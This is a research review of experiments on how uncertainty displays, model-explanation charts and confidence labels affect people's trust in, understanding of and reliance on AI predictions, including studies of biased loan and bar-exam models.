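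Chart makers may lose little trust by showing uncertainty, even though people have low trust in two conflicting forecasts. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles et al., 2020) reports five experiments with 5,780 people, one of them on the BBC News website, that added uncertainty to written statements about topics such as immigration and global warming. Readers noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the numbers and in the source fell only slightly. Most of the loss occurred when the statement described the uncertainty in words instead of giving a numerical range.

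The 2026 experiment on thematic maps found clearer evidence that showing uncertainty can reduce trust. Its 161 participants rated maps on topics such as health, crime and housing. Some saw maps without uncertainty, and others saw maps that marked less certain estimates with blurrier circles for each state. Trust was generally lower when the maps showed uncertainty, and it fell further as the uncertainty increased. But trust in maps with mostly low uncertainty did not differ significantly from trust in maps that showed none. The blur mainly made readers doubt the accuracy of the data, and had less effect on how honest or dependable they thought the map was.

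This is roughly how readers should react. An estimate from a small sample deserves less trust than one from a large sample, and a reader who sees only sharp circles can't tell which estimates come from small samples. The higher trust in the plain maps is therefore a poor argument for hiding the uncertainty. However, blurry circles are also harder to read, so some of the lost trust may have been a reaction to the drawing rather than to the uncertainty.

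The two studies are compatible if readers react to both the amount of uncertainty and how clearly the author expresses it. Readers can see how large the uncertainty is from a numerical range, but they have to guess when the author only writes "some uncertainty".

Designers can let readers control how much uncertainty a chart shows. Hu, Endert and Xiong (2026), in *Interaction Modulates Visual Interpretation and Trust in Uncertainty Visualizations*, showed people humidity forecasts for two cities, either as confidence intervals or as several separate forecasts. People trusted the interactive versions more than fixed charts with the same information and predicted larger differences between the cities, but they were no more confident in their answers. The researchers did not report whether the larger differences were more accurate, so people may have trusted the interactive charts more while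 overestimating the difference.

Fansher, Walls and colleagues (2025), in *Narrative visualizations*, tested a chart that explained step by step why a Thanksgiving dinner for ten carried a 40% risk of COVID-19 when 4% of the community was infected. In a follow-up study, they found that such charts increased trust in the data by making people feel that they understood it. That feeling doesn't guarantee that the figure is right. If each of ten guests independently has a 4% chance of being infected, the chance that at least one is infected is 1 − 0.96¹⁰, or about 34%.

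### Whether a chart persuades just by being there

Another worry is that people trust any chart because it looks scientific. *Blinded with science* (Tal and Wansink, 2014) reported evidence for this. *People Are More Swayed by Things That Look Sciencey* (Preston, 2014) describes an experiment in which 61 people read about an invented drug that reduced the chance of catching a cold from 87% to 47%. Half of them also saw a simple bar chart of the two numbers. Of those who read only the text, 68% said the drug really reduced illness, compared with 97% of those who also saw the chart.

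In a second experiment, the text repeated the numbers for people who saw no chart. The chart still raised ratings of the drug's effectiveness, although both groups remembered the numbers equally well. People who said they believed in science were more easily swayed. In a third experiment, a chemical formula had a similar effect. People who saw it thought a drug would work for almost six hours, compared with just under four for those who didn't.

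The first experiment had only about 30 people in each group, so the rough 95% confidence interval for the 29-percentage-point difference is wide, from 11 to 47 points. It is also unclear whether the chart misled anyone. According to the text, the drug greatly reduced illness, so "yes" was the right answer, and the people who saw the chart gave it more often.

Dragicevic and Jansen (2017), in *Blinded with Science or Informed by Charts?*, tested the alternative explanation that the chart had helped people judge how well the drug worked. They ran four replications with 623 people on two online platforms. Text with a chart was no more persuasive than text alone, and sometimes less. The chart seemed to improve understanding, though probably only a little. Dragicevic and Jansen allow that the original effect might appear under particular conditions.

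Journals have retracted or corrected many of Wansink's other papers because of problems with the data. In Discover's *Three Years Later, Coauthor of "Blinded with Science" Paper Has Made Some Ironic Retractions*, Tal said that he had designed, run and analysed this study himself, and that another researcher had reanalysed one of its datasets and found the same results. The four replications are much stronger evidence because they used new participants, whereas a reanalysis of the same data can only detect mistakes in the calculations. They leave little reason to think that a plain bar chart generally persuades people just by looking scientific.

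### Trust and correct reading

Trust ratings and choices help predict whether people will use a chart, but a format can get high average ratings even when readers can't tell good models from bad ones. Suppose readers rate a sound model 75 and a faulty one 70 when both appear in one format, but 65 and 35 in another. The first format has the higher average, but the second is far more useful to a reviewer, who has to tell the two models apart. None of the main format comparisons described here varied whether the model was sound or faulty.

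The ranking of formats by trust also varies between experiments. People trusted an interval most in the COVID-19 experiments, where the alternatives were mostly charts with many overlapping lines, but chose intervals least in the first election experiment, where they could choose text or dots instead. An earlier study by some of the same researchers, conducted during the 2022 midterm elections, found that people trusted intervals most.

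People can both trust a chart format and read it accurately. They often chose quantile dotplots in the simulated elections, and participants in the bus experiments estimated probabilities and made decisions well with them. When trust and accuracy conflict, a designer has good reason to start with the format that people read correctly and then try to increase trust in it, for example with a step-by-step explanation like the one Fansher and colleagues tested.

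## Experiments on charts that explain how a model decides

Most of the trust experiments used sound models or equally good forecasts. Other researchers have given people a discriminatory model, along with a chart that explains its decisions, to test whether the chart helps them notice the discrimination.

### Reading one loan decision

Suppose a bank's model scores each applicant from 0% to 100%, and the bank lends to anyone who scores above 50%. The average score over all applicants is 30%. A 29-year-old woman with a degree, who works 45 hours a week in sales, applies for a loan. The chart explaining her score starts from the average, called the base value, and adds one bar for each feature.

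| Feature | Contribution (percentage points) | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Base value | | 30% |
| Occupation: sales | +4 | 34% |
| Age: 29 | −8 | 26% |
| Hours: 45 a week | +9 | 35% |
| Sex: female | −11 | 24% |
| Education: degree | +18 | 42% |

She ends up at 42%, so the bank turns her down. A waterfall plot draws these steps as bars, each starting where the previous one ended. A force plot joins the bars into a single strip, with the positive contributions on one side of the final score and the negative ones on the other. A plain bar chart starts every bar at zero, so the reader has to add up the contributions.

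SHAP computes the contributions with a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. Suppose the average score is 30%, knowing only an applicant's education raises it to 40%, knowing only her hours raises it to 36%, and knowing both raises it to 54%. Education adds 10 points if it comes first and 18 if it comes second, so its bar is the average, 14. By the same reasoning, the bar for hours is 10. The two bars add up to 24, the full rise from 30% to 54%. LIME instead generates cases similar to the applicant's, runs them through the model and fits a simple linear model to the results. Its bars show how sensitive the score is to each feature, and they need not add up to the score.

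The bar for sex compares the woman with the average applicant, so it shows that her sex counted against her but understates the gap between her and a man with the same record. If two-thirds of applicants are men and sex affects every score equally, a man's bar would be +5.5, and an otherwise identical man would score 58.5%. A reader who subtracts the woman's bar from her score might conclude that he would have scored only 53%.

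*Evaluating the utility of feature importance visualizations in SHAP* (Collaris, Liang and colleagues, 2026) found that this kind of mistake is very common. The researchers showed 546 people with at least a bachelor's degree charts explaining a model's predictions of house prices in Boston. When asked what would happen to the predicted price if a feature increased, 91% inferred a rise or a fall, although SHAP values alone can't settle the question. The researchers suspect that people used common sense, for instance that more crime makes houses cheaper, in which case their answers described the housing market rather than the model.

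Collaris and colleagues also compared the three ways of drawing the bars. People did equally well with plain bar charts and waterfall plots, even on questions about adding contributions, which waterfall plots are meant to make easier. They did worse with force plots, mainly when a force plot was the first chart they saw. In a second experiment with redesigned plots, this disadvantage was less clear. People who reported knowing more about AI found the charts more informative but answered slightly fewer questions correctly.

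### Charts that make bias visible

In *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?*, Kaufman, Endres and colleagues (2025) tested charts explaining a model with a known bias against women. They recruited 818 people, most with little or no knowledge of machine learning. The model used age, education, occupation, working hours and sex to recommend approving or denying loans. The researchers had trained it on census data in which far more men than women had high incomes, and in a test it recommended loans for 24% of men and 1.4% of women.

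Each participant saw seven scenarios, all explained with the same type of chart. Three were about men and three about women. The seventh showed a man and a woman who were otherwise identical, but the model approved only one of them. Every participant therefore saw direct evidence of discrimination, regardless of chart type.

To measure comprehension, the researchers asked three questions about each scenario: whether the model would approve the loan, which feature mattered most, and which features pushed the decision towards yes or no. The comprehension score was the number of correct answers. Participants also rated their trust in the model and answered four yes-or-no questions about bias, such as whether the model was fair.

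The first part of the study compared six charts from five software tools, with 438 participants. All the charts showed the same feature contributions in the same order, so the results concern how the charts were drawn, not the methods behind them.

| Chart | What it shows | Comprehension | Perceived bias | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | Bars to the left and right, with a table and the model's probabilities | 41.2 | 14.2 | 50.2 |
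| SHAP waterfall | Bars that build up to the prediction | 39.7 | 12.6 | 52.0 |
| SHAP force | A single strip of positive and negative contributions | 38.7 | 15.0 | 45.8 |
| ELI5 | A coloured table of contributions | 36.3 | 13.9 | 51.4 |
| Ceteris-paribus profiles | A separate graph for each feature, showing how the prediction would change with it | 23.9 | 10.5 | 58.3 |
| Anchors | A rule under which the model keeps making the same decision | 23.0 | 11.9 | 53.9 |

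The two charts that people understood least were the ones they trusted most. Across individuals, the correlation between comprehension and trust was −0.28, so differences in comprehension account for only about 8% of the variation in trust. Kaufman and colleagues attribute the relationship to perceived bias. In their statistical model, each extra point of comprehension was associated with 0.27 more points of perceived bias, and each point of perceived bias with 2.35 fewer points of trust. Through perceived bias, then, each extra point of comprehension was associated with about 0.63 fewer points of trust. Once the model included perceived bias, comprehension had no clear effect of its own.

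The ranking has some weaknesses. The comprehension questions asked for the size and direction of each feature's effect, which four of the charts displayed but readers had to work out from the other two. Kaufman and colleagues acknowledge that ceteris-paribus profiles were not designed to show which feature matters most. The bias score also counted people who said the model did not use all the features it should, so someone who thought a lender should look at credit history would have raised the score without noticing anything about sex.

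Participants were poor judges of their own comprehension, with a correlation of only 0.33 between how well they thought they understood the model and how well they did. Their trust was 1.26 standard deviations higher when they expected to get a loan, or expected a refusal and agreed with it. This difference is much larger than any effect of the charts, but it is a correlation, and people who already trusted the model may have been more willing to agree with it.

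### Changing the chart, then the model

To test whether these relationships were causal, Kaufman and colleagues ran three further comparisons. The table gives the effects in standard deviations.

| Change | Comprehension | Perceived bias | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding explicit values to ceteris-paribus profiles | +0.68 | +0.22 | −0.26 |
| Replacing the biased model with a fairer one | −0.16 | −0.33 | +0.44 |
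| Using a more complex chart of the same biased model | −0.07 | −0.27 | +0.20 |

In the first comparison, people could hover over a graph to see the model's prediction and each feature's contribution as numbers. They understood the biased model better and trusted it less.

The researchers then trained a second model to approve men and women at similar rates, and to do the same for older and younger people. It was 79.0% accurate, compared with 81.4% for the original. People trusted the fairer model more, which is what a reviewer's chart should achieve. Some still considered it discriminatory just because it used sex and age.

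In the third comparison, one group saw a simplified chart without axes, while the other could also open a ceteris-paribus graph for each feature. The model was equally biased for both groups and comprehension hardly differed, but people with the more complex chart perceived less bias and trusted the model more. This increase in trust was nearly half as large as the increase from making the model fairer. The result is more worrying than the earlier ones because a company could, by changing only the chart, gain some of the trust that a fairer model would earn.

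These effects are small, and the evidence for the smallest is weaker than it looks. With about 76 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval for an effect of 0.20 would run from roughly −0.12 to 0.52. Kaufman and colleagues report a p-value below 0.001, which suggests that they treated each person's seven ratings as independent. One person's ratings of the same model tend to be similar, so seven of them provide less information than ratings from seven people. The effect of explicit values on comprehension is large enough to be convincing despite this problem, but the effect of the more complex chart on trust needs a larger replication.

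### Trust junk

Even if better explanations make people trust a biased model less, adding more information may not be safe. In *Trust Junk and Evil Knobs*, Wall, Matzen and colleagues argue that even well-meaning designers can produce "trust junk" if they keep adding detail. The term, which echoes "chart junk" (decoration that clutters a graph), refers to charts that raise trust without any meaningful connection to the model or its data. Their examples include the logos of respected organisations and references to technical papers that the reader can't use. They also cite research in which explanations containing no information raised trust as much as real ones.

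*"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (Correll, Havens and Nourani, 2026) tested the idea with an extreme case. Its "AI system" predicted whether law graduates would pass the bar exam, using real records of about 20,000 candidates from the 1990s. The system's only rule was to predict that every Black man would fail and everyone else would pass, regardless of grades or class rank.

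The researchers randomly assigned 83 people to one of three displays:

- **Baseline:** the candidate's profile, the model's prediction and a note on where the model came from, including the name of a prestigious university.
- **Model:** the same, plus statistics on the model's accuracy.
- **Everything:** all of this, plus histograms showing how the candidate compared with others on each feature, and short profiles of three similar candidates.

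All the added information was accurate, but none of it showed how the model made its decisions. Participants reviewed eight candidates and judged whether each would pass. Those who saw everything agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% in the other two groups combined, a difference of about one candidate in eight. Their average trust score was 25.3, against 16.8 for the baseline group. The group that also saw accuracy statistics scored 20.1, which did not differ significantly from either of the other groups.

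Nobody fully identified the rule. Three people, one in each group, identified part of it, for example by naming race and family income. In the baseline group, 12 of 28 people mentioned a problem with race or gender, and fewer did so in the groups with more information. One participant wrote, "It's fair in that it has no racial or gender bias."

The fairness ratings are less convincing. Of the four questions, only the one about race showed a significant difference between groups, averaging 3.9 out of 7 for the baseline and 4.8 for both of the others. Its p-value of 0.035 would not meet the stricter threshold that statisticians normally apply when testing four questions at once. The results for agreement and trust are stronger, but each group had fewer than 30 people, so the size of the effects is uncertain. The last step added the histograms and the similar candidates together, so the experiment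 can't show which of them mattered.

### Why 93.7% was a bad score

The display showed that the model was 93.7% accurate, but a model that passed every candidate would have been 94.8% accurate, because that share of the candidates passed. For every 1,000 candidates, this model made 63 mistakes, compared with 52 for one that passed everyone.

The two models disagree only about Black men. The discriminatory model fails all of them, which corrects the other model's prediction for those who really failed but introduces a mistake for those who passed. It makes 11 more mistakes per 1,000 candidates than the other model, so the Black men who passed must outnumber those who failed by 11 per 1,000 candidates. The discriminatory model was therefore wrong about most of the people it failed. A reader who saw only the overall accuracy could not have known this, because Black men were a small share of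 the candidates.

A bar chart of the model's predicted pass rate by race and gender would have exposed the rule immediately, with one bar at 0% and all the others at 100%. An explanation chart would also have exposed it, because only race and gender would have had bars of any length. Correll and colleagues deliberately left out such charts. They also showed whether the three similar candidates had really passed, not what the model predicted for them, which helped hide that the model failed every Black man.

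### Adding a written explanation

In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) found that people trusted models more when explanation charts came with text written by a language model. Each of the 128 participants saw seven charts with and without the text. On five-point scales, the text raised agreement with "I understand how the model works" by 0.35 points and trust in the prediction by 0.26. Nearly all of the increase in trust was associated with the increase in perceived understanding.

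This looks like the opposite of what Kaufman and colleagues found, but Truss and colleagues asked people whether they felt they understood the model and did not test whether they did. They also didn't choose models because they had a known fault, so the experiment can't show whether the extra trust was deserved. Some of the text may even have been trust junk, raising readers' trust in the prediction without helping them read the chart. The researchers had instructed the language model to include any relevant improvements in accuracy, and the text beside a chart of a faulty circuit board reported that such charts had raised inspectors' accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3%.

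### Noticing bias and minding it

People may also see that a model is biased and use it anyway. Gaba, Kaufman and colleagues (2023) studied this before the experiments on explanation charts. In *My Model is Unfair, Do People Even Care?*, they asked 1,326 people to choose repeatedly between two investment models. One gave men and women the same return, such as 50%. The other had a higher average return but favoured one gender, such as 40% for men and 80% for women. The charts showed the models' past returns, not the reasons for their decisions.

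Participants chose the fair model 49.8% of the time when the returns were shown as text and 34.8% when they were shown as bars. Gaba and colleagues suggest that numbers make it easier to work out the difference between men and women, while bars draw attention to the largest return. But in a second experiment, with 410 people and several versions of each format, participants chose the fair model slightly more often with bars (42.7%) than with text (41.0%). The researchers argue that the results don't conflict, because the second experiment tested only two levels of bias. Even so, text clearly doesn't have an advantage in every situation, so designers can't count on it.

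A direct warning had a more noticeable effect. In a third experiment, 209 people saw bar charts, some with a note that one of the models was "unfair to a specific gender". They chose the fair model 38.0% of the time without a warning and 54.2% of the time when the warning was on the biased model. When the researchers put the warning on the fair model, the figure fell to 25.4%, even though that model's two bars were visibly equal. Many people evidently relied more on the label than on the data next to it.

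Participants were investing imaginary money, and the biased model paid more on average, so choosing it wasn't necessarily a mistake. When it favoured their own gender and they were investing for themselves, only 17.3% of men and 26.1% of women chose the fair model, compared with 49.6% of men and 68.5% of women when it favoured the other gender. These choices reflect both what participants noticed and what they wanted, so the low figures don't show that they missed the bias.

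### Evidence of the fault

Kaufman et al. and Correll et al. both gave some people more information about a discriminatory model. Trust fell in the loan study and rose in the bar exam study, most likely because only the loan study's information was relevant to the fault. The explicit values in that study showed how much the applicant's sex had affected the decision. The histograms in the bar exam study showed how a candidate's grades compared with other people's, which suggested that the model had considered grades when it hadn't.

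The questions may also have contributed. Kaufman and colleagues asked about discriminating factors after every scenario, which would prompt almost anyone to look for them. Correll and colleagues asked about fairness only after participants had judged all eight candidates. Ordinary reviewers have no such question on the screen, so their situation is probably closer to that of Correll and colleagues' participants.

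Evidence also has to be easy to read. Unlike the bars of a SHAP chart, a ceteris-paribus profile for sex shows directly how the score would change if the applicant were a man. It is arguably the best evidence of discrimination in any of the six charts, but people who saw these profiles perceived the least bias. They had to compare several graphs to work out what mattered, and many apparently couldn't.

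A clear explanation of one decision can miss a fault that appears only across many decisions. Suppose the bank removes sex from its model, but the model penalises part-time work, and most part-time applicants are women. The explanation chart for a rejected woman would have a bar for hours and none for sex, so each decision might look reasonable. A reviewer would also need a chart of approval rates for men and women, which would show the difference but not whether there was a good reason for it.

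Both studies tested extreme models, which affects their findings differently. Real models rarely follow a rule as crude as failing every Black man, and if people miss that, they will probably miss subtler discrimination too. But the loan study may overstate how often explanation charts expose bias. Its model had only five inputs, and one was sex, which many people already associate with discrimination. With fifty inputs and a less familiar fault, the important bar would be much harder to find. Correll and colleagues did not test a display that added a chart of pass rates by group to the irrelevant charts, so it is unknown whether people would have noticed it among them.

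## Experiments on decisions made with a model's advice

Irrelevant charts made people in the bar exam study agree more often with a discriminatory model. Agreement alone doesn't show that a model changed anyone's mind, so researchers often ask each question twice, before and after people see the model's advice.

### Answering before and after the advice

In the judge-advisor design, people answer a question, see the model's advice in one of several formats, and then give a final answer. This lets researchers count correct switches, from a wrong answer to the model's right one, and mistaken switches, from a right answer to a wrong one.

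Suppose a reviewer judges 100 yes-or-no cases. Working alone, the reviewer is right in 72 and the model in 80. They agree in 60 cases and are both right in 56 of those. They disagree in the other 40, where the model is right in 24 and the reviewer in 16. Only these 40 cases show how much the reviewer relies on the model.

*Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) describes two measures for such cases. Relative AI reliance is the share of the 24 cases in which the reviewer switches to the model's correct answer. Relative self-reliance is the share of the 16 cases in which the reviewer keeps a correct answer despite the model's wrong advice. The table compares two imaginary reviewers, Ana and Ben, who both start from the answers above.

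| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Correct switches (out of 24) | 20 | 14 |
| Mistaken switches (out of 16) | 10 | 6 |
| Relative AI reliance | 83% | 58% |
| Relative self-reliance | 38% | 63% |
| Final answers correct (out of 100) | 82 | 80 |

Ana defers to the model more easily and makes more mistaken switches, but she gives more correct answers because the model is usually right when they disagree. Both reviewers do much better than they did alone. Whether 80 or 82 is a good score depends on what a perfect reviewer could have achieved with the same information.

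### The best possible score

Wu, Guo and colleagues (2023) propose a way to calculate this in *The Rational Agent Benchmark for Data Visualization*. They imagine a rational agent that knows how often each outcome occurs, reads the display perfectly and always makes the choice with the highest expected payoff. The agent's score without the display is the baseline, and its score with the display is the benchmark. The difference is the most the display can be worth in that task.

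In their example, someone decides each evening whether to salt a car park. Salting on a night that stays above freezing loses 10 points, not salting on a freezing night loses 100, and the other two outcomes lose nothing. The forecast low is always 5°C, but its standard deviation is 2, 3, 4 or 5 degrees, each equally often.

| Standard deviation | Chance of freezing | Expected score without salt | Expected score with salt |
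|---|---|---|---|
| 2°C | 0.6% | −0.6 | −9.9 |
| 3°C | 4.8% | −4.8 | −9.5 |
| 4°C | 10.6% | −10.6 | −8.9 |
| 5°C | 15.9% | −15.9 | −8.4 |
| Average | 8.0% | −8.0 | −9.2 |

Without a display, the agent's best choice is never to salt, which averages −7.96 points a night. An agent who sees the standard deviation salts only when it is 4 or 5 degrees and averages −5.69. The display can therefore raise the average by up to 2.27 points a night. If participants averaged −6.8, they would have gained about half of that.

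A poor score can have several causes, and the method can separate them if participants also report how likely they think freezing is. Salting pays when the chance of freezing is above 10/110, or about 9%. Suppose three groups all average −7.96 and a fourth reaches the benchmark:

| Display | Reported chances of freezing on the four kinds of night | Average score | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
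| Average temperature only | 8%, 8%, 8%, 8% | −7.96 | The display lacks the necessary information |
| Average with interval | 8%, 8%, 8%, 8% | −7.96 | People did not take in the interval |
| Average with interval | 1%, 2%, 4%, 6% | −7.96 | People took in the interval but underestimated the risk |
| Average with interval | 1%, 5%, 11%, 16% | −5.69 | Nothing |

Nobody could have done better with the average alone, which Wu and colleagues call information loss, so the remedy there is a different chart. In the second row, people gave the same answer whatever the chart showed, which is belief loss. The people in the third row never salted either, but their answers rose with the risk. They would have reached the benchmark if they had learned to salt whenever their answer was 4% or more. This is optimization loss, and these people need help turning what they saw into a decision more than they need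 a new chart.

Wu and colleagues applied the method to the bus-stop and fantasy-sports experiments. In the bus experiment, a person who ignored the display and always arrived at the same well-chosen time could have earned between 90% and 96% of the best payoff, depending on the scenario. People using 50-dot plots reached 97%, which was roughly half of the available gain over this baseline. People given no uncertainty information reached 92%, about what they could have earned without looking at the screen.

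In the fantasy-sports game, the best average score was $1.57 million a round without a chart and $1.77 million with one. People's decisions came fairly close to the higher figure. Their estimates of how often the new player would improve the score were less useful, mostly because of how people expressed them. When Wu and colleagues replaced each estimate with the actual frequency that went with it, much of the loss disappeared, which means people had learned more from the charts than their estimates showed.

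### Relying too much, or in the wrong cases

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, apply the same idea to advice. Their rational agent sees both the person's first answer and the model's advice, and chooses between them. Suppose the model in Ana and Ben's task labels its confidence "high" or "low", and their 40 disagreements with it divide as follows:

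| Model's confidence | Disagreements | Model right | Reviewer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 20 | 16 | 4 |
| Low | 20 | 8 | 12 |

The best policy is to follow the model when its confidence is high and overrule it when its confidence is low. With the 56 cases in which both were right, that gives 56 + 16 + 12 = 84 correct answers. Someone who always follows the model gets 80, so using the labels well adds 4 correct answers per 100 cases.

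Ana follows the model in all 20 high-confidence disagreements. She cannot tell the low-confidence ones apart, so she follows it in half of them. In total she follows it 30 times when 20 would be ideal, and she loses 2 of the 4 available cases as a result. Guo and colleagues call this reliance loss. Ben follows the model the ideal 20 times, but in 15 high-confidence disagreements and 5 low-confidence ones. Because he often overrules the model in the wrong cases, he loses all 4 available cases and does no better than if he had approved everything. Guo and colleagues call this discrimination loss.

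Guo and colleagues reanalysed three experiments from 2019 to 2021. In one, by Lai and Tan, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. The model was so much better at this than people that even a rational agent could hardly have improved on it by also using their answers, whatever the display. People who saw a statement of the model's accuracy did better than those who saw a heatmap explaining its prediction, mainly because they were better at telling when to follow the model.

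In another experiment, by Bansal and colleagues, people answered questions from the American law school admission test with advice from a model that was about as good at them as they were. Together they did better than either did alone. Bansal and colleagues suspected that explanations had failed to help because they made people rely too much on the model. Guo and colleagues confirm that people relied on it too much but find that this lowered their performance only a little. Most of the lost performance came from following the model in the wrong cases, so a general warning to trust it less would have done little good.

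This result depends partly on how the benchmark is calculated. No two exam questions are alike, so the benchmark in the main analysis was an agent who in effect knew the right answer to every question. That standard is impossible to meet, and it makes discrimination loss look larger. Guo and colleagues also calculated a more cautious benchmark by grouping similar cases, and they reached the same conclusions.

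The third experiment, by Fogliato and colleagues, tested whether answering before seeing the model's advice affects accuracy. People predicted whether defendants would be re-arrested, and some saw the advice from the start. The original analysis found no clear difference in accuracy between the groups. Guo and colleagues suggest reconsidering this finding because the best possible scores also differed between the groups.

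### Showing how sure the model is

If most of the loss comes from following the model in the wrong cases, showing people how certain each prediction is should help. Marusich, Bakdash and colleagues tested this with 445 online participants in *Using AI Uncertainty Quantification to Improve Human Decision-Making* (2023). Each participant read 40 short profiles and made a yes-or-no prediction for each, such as whether a student would pass a class. One group had no help, another saw the model's prediction, and a third also saw how certain that prediction was. The model was a random forest, which combines the votes of many simple decision trees, and it was right in 76% to 88% of cases, depending on the dataset.

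People were most accurate, and their confidence best matched their accuracy, when they saw the model's uncertainty along with its prediction. But judging by the test statistics, adding the uncertainty improved accuracy only about a quarter as much as adding the prediction had, and the improvement was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049). Only 7 of the 148 people who saw the uncertainty were more accurate than the model, compared with 2 of the 150 who saw the prediction alone.

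A second experiment with 600 people compared a needle with a dotplot, and a single probability with a range of probabilities. The researchers expected the range to work better than the single value, and the dotplot to show it better than the needle. They found no meaningful difference in accuracy or in how well participants' confidence matched their accuracy. Format mattered more in the bus experiments, perhaps because riders had to find a particular point on a distribution, while these participants only needed to see roughly how sure the model was.

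Marusich and colleagues obtained the uncertainty by making 100 slightly altered copies of each profile and running them through the model. They checked the results with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 or 0). Scores below about 0.25 almost always meant that the model was right. But any model that picks the more probable of two answers will score below 0.25 when it is right and above 0.25 when it is wrong, so the check doesn't show that the probabilities were calibrated. The researchers also did not ask participants for answers before showing them the advice, so they could not count how often people changed their answers correctly or mistakenly.

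*Evaluating the Impact of Uncertainty Visualization on Model Reliance* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2023) compared five displays. Participants estimated how graduate school applicants would rank against others, from 0 to 100. Two displays, a table and a set of histograms, gave only the applicant's details. The other three added a statistical model's prediction, either alone, with a violin plot of its uncertainty, or with a row of question marks in which more gold marks meant more uncertainty. Each participant judged the same six applicants with every display, without being told this. The researchers ran the experiment with 50 people, then repeated it with 27 others and new applicants. The table shows how often people adopted the model's prediction instead of giving their own.

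| Model's uncertainty | Group | Prediction only | Violin plot | Question marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | First (50 people) | 59% | 65% | 74% |
| Low | Second (27 people) | 56% | 69% | 70% |
| High | First (50 people) | 58% | 53% | 52% |
| High | Second (27 people) | 38% | 44% | 30% |

Showing uncertainty made people more willing to adopt the prediction when the uncertainty was low. When it was high, the effect was inconclusive, though people in both groups adopted the prediction least often with the question marks. Neither display of uncertainty made the final estimates significantly more accurate than the prediction alone.

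Participants trusted the model more with the violin plot, but their choices followed its uncertainty more closely with the question marks, and they mentioned uncertainty more often when explaining those choices. A designer relying on trust ratings would have picked the violin plot. However, the differences between the two formats were small and not statistically significant in both groups. Zhao and colleagues also chose the "high uncertainty" applicants partly because their actual results were unusual for the model. A real system can't select its difficult cases that way, so its uncertainty may predict its errors less well.

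### When the stated confidence is wrong

In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the stated confidence is misleading. They gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles with five possible answers each. Participants answered alone, then saw advice from a simulated AI, presented as highly, moderately or slightly confident, and could change their answer. The researchers scripted the advice to be right on 10 of the 20 puzzles. In an earlier pilot, people working alone got about 26% right.

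In eight puzzles, the advice was either right with high confidence or wrong with low confidence. In seven, it was either right with low confidence or wrong with high confidence, and in the other five the confidence was moderate. Participants' accuracy rose by 20 percentage points after the advice when the confidence matched whether the advice was right, but by only 2 points when it didn't.

The researchers also calculated an index of automation bias, which is above 1 when people who had been right gave in to wrong advice more often than they resisted it. It was 0.14 when the model's confidence matched the correctness of its advice and 0.46 when it didn't, so most people resisted in both cases. Their index of conservatism bias is above 1 when people who had been wrong rejected correct advice more often than they accepted it. It rose from 0.54 to 6.29 when the confidence didn't match, which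 means most of these people ignored advice that could have helped them. By this measure, low confidence on a correct answer did more harm than high confidence on a wrong one.

In the matching cases, which Fregosi and colleagues call "calibrated", the advice was always right when confidence was high. A model that is calibrated in the usual sense is still sometimes wrong when highly confident. The 20-point gain therefore shows how much near-perfect labels could help, and the 2-point gain shows what happens when labels are reversed. The gain from real confidence scores should fall somewhere between the two. All participants also saw the same puzzles in the same order, so differences between the puzzles could account for part of the gap.

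People could barely tell which confidence labels deserved their attention. They rated the advice's usefulness at 2.21 out of 4 when the confidence matched and 2.09 when it didn't, but at 2.48 when the confidence was high and 1.87 when it was low. This gives developers a reason to exaggerate a model's confidence. Fregosi and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou in which overstating a model's confidence sometimes improved people's accuracy. That could happen if people normally discount good advice too much, but the exaggeration would also make wrong advice more persuasive.

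### Uncertainty within a language model's answer

A classifier can give one confidence score for one label, but a paragraph written by a language model may contain several claims, some much less certain than others. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, tested where in the answer to show the uncertainty. They asked 192 people eight difficult medical questions and showed them answers written by gpt-4o-mini, a small model from 2024 that newer ones have since overtaken. The researchers chose four correct answers and four incorrect ones. Participants could follow links or search the web before deciding. A control group saw the answers alone, and three other groups saw them with one of these additions:

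- a bar showing one uncertainty score for the whole answer
- a diagram of the main claim and the arguments for and against it, each with its own score
- red shading behind individual words, darker where the model had given the word a lower probability

Shading the words raised agreement with the model from 67.4% in the control group to 73.0%. Agreement rose by about 6 points both when the model's answer was right (from 82.7% to 88.6%) and when it was wrong (from 51.7% to 57.3%), so people followed the model more without getting better at telling when it was right. The shading may also have been a poor measure of whether an answer was right, because a model can give a word a low probability when a synonym would do just as well, and can give high probabilities to the words of a false statement.

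The argument diagram did not raise agreement, but it reduced checking. People shown the diagram searched the web in 24.7% of cases, compared with 34.2% in the control group. They also clicked fewer links, although the paper gives inconsistent figures for how many. Yet their confidence in their own answers fell from 4.25 to 3.96 out of 5.

Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the diagram may have been clear enough for people to judge the answer without outside sources. If so, people who saw it should have been at least as accurate as the control group, with less effort. Their accuracy was 64.6%, compared with 65.7% in the control group. This difference is well within chance, so the experiment neither supports nor rules out the explanation. None of the three displays significantly changed accuracy or the time people took.

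The displays also differed in how the researchers obtained the uncertainty. The shading used the model's word probabilities, while the other two used scores that the model gave itself when asked. The researchers then applied a calibration method to the diagram's scores. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of the format from the effect of its numbers. Newer models may make fewer errors on such questions, but people would not necessarily get better at noticing the errors that remain.

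### Sharp and gradual shading

Reviewers of medical forecasts may wait years to learn whether a prediction was right. In *Shades of Uncertainty*, Reyes, Massoumi and colleagues (2026) showed people an AI's predictions of whether patients would develop Alzheimer's disease within two years. Coloured bands stood for normal cognition, mild impairment and Alzheimer's. One format marked high uncertainty with black rows at the edge of the image, and the other also made the colours duller as uncertainty increased.

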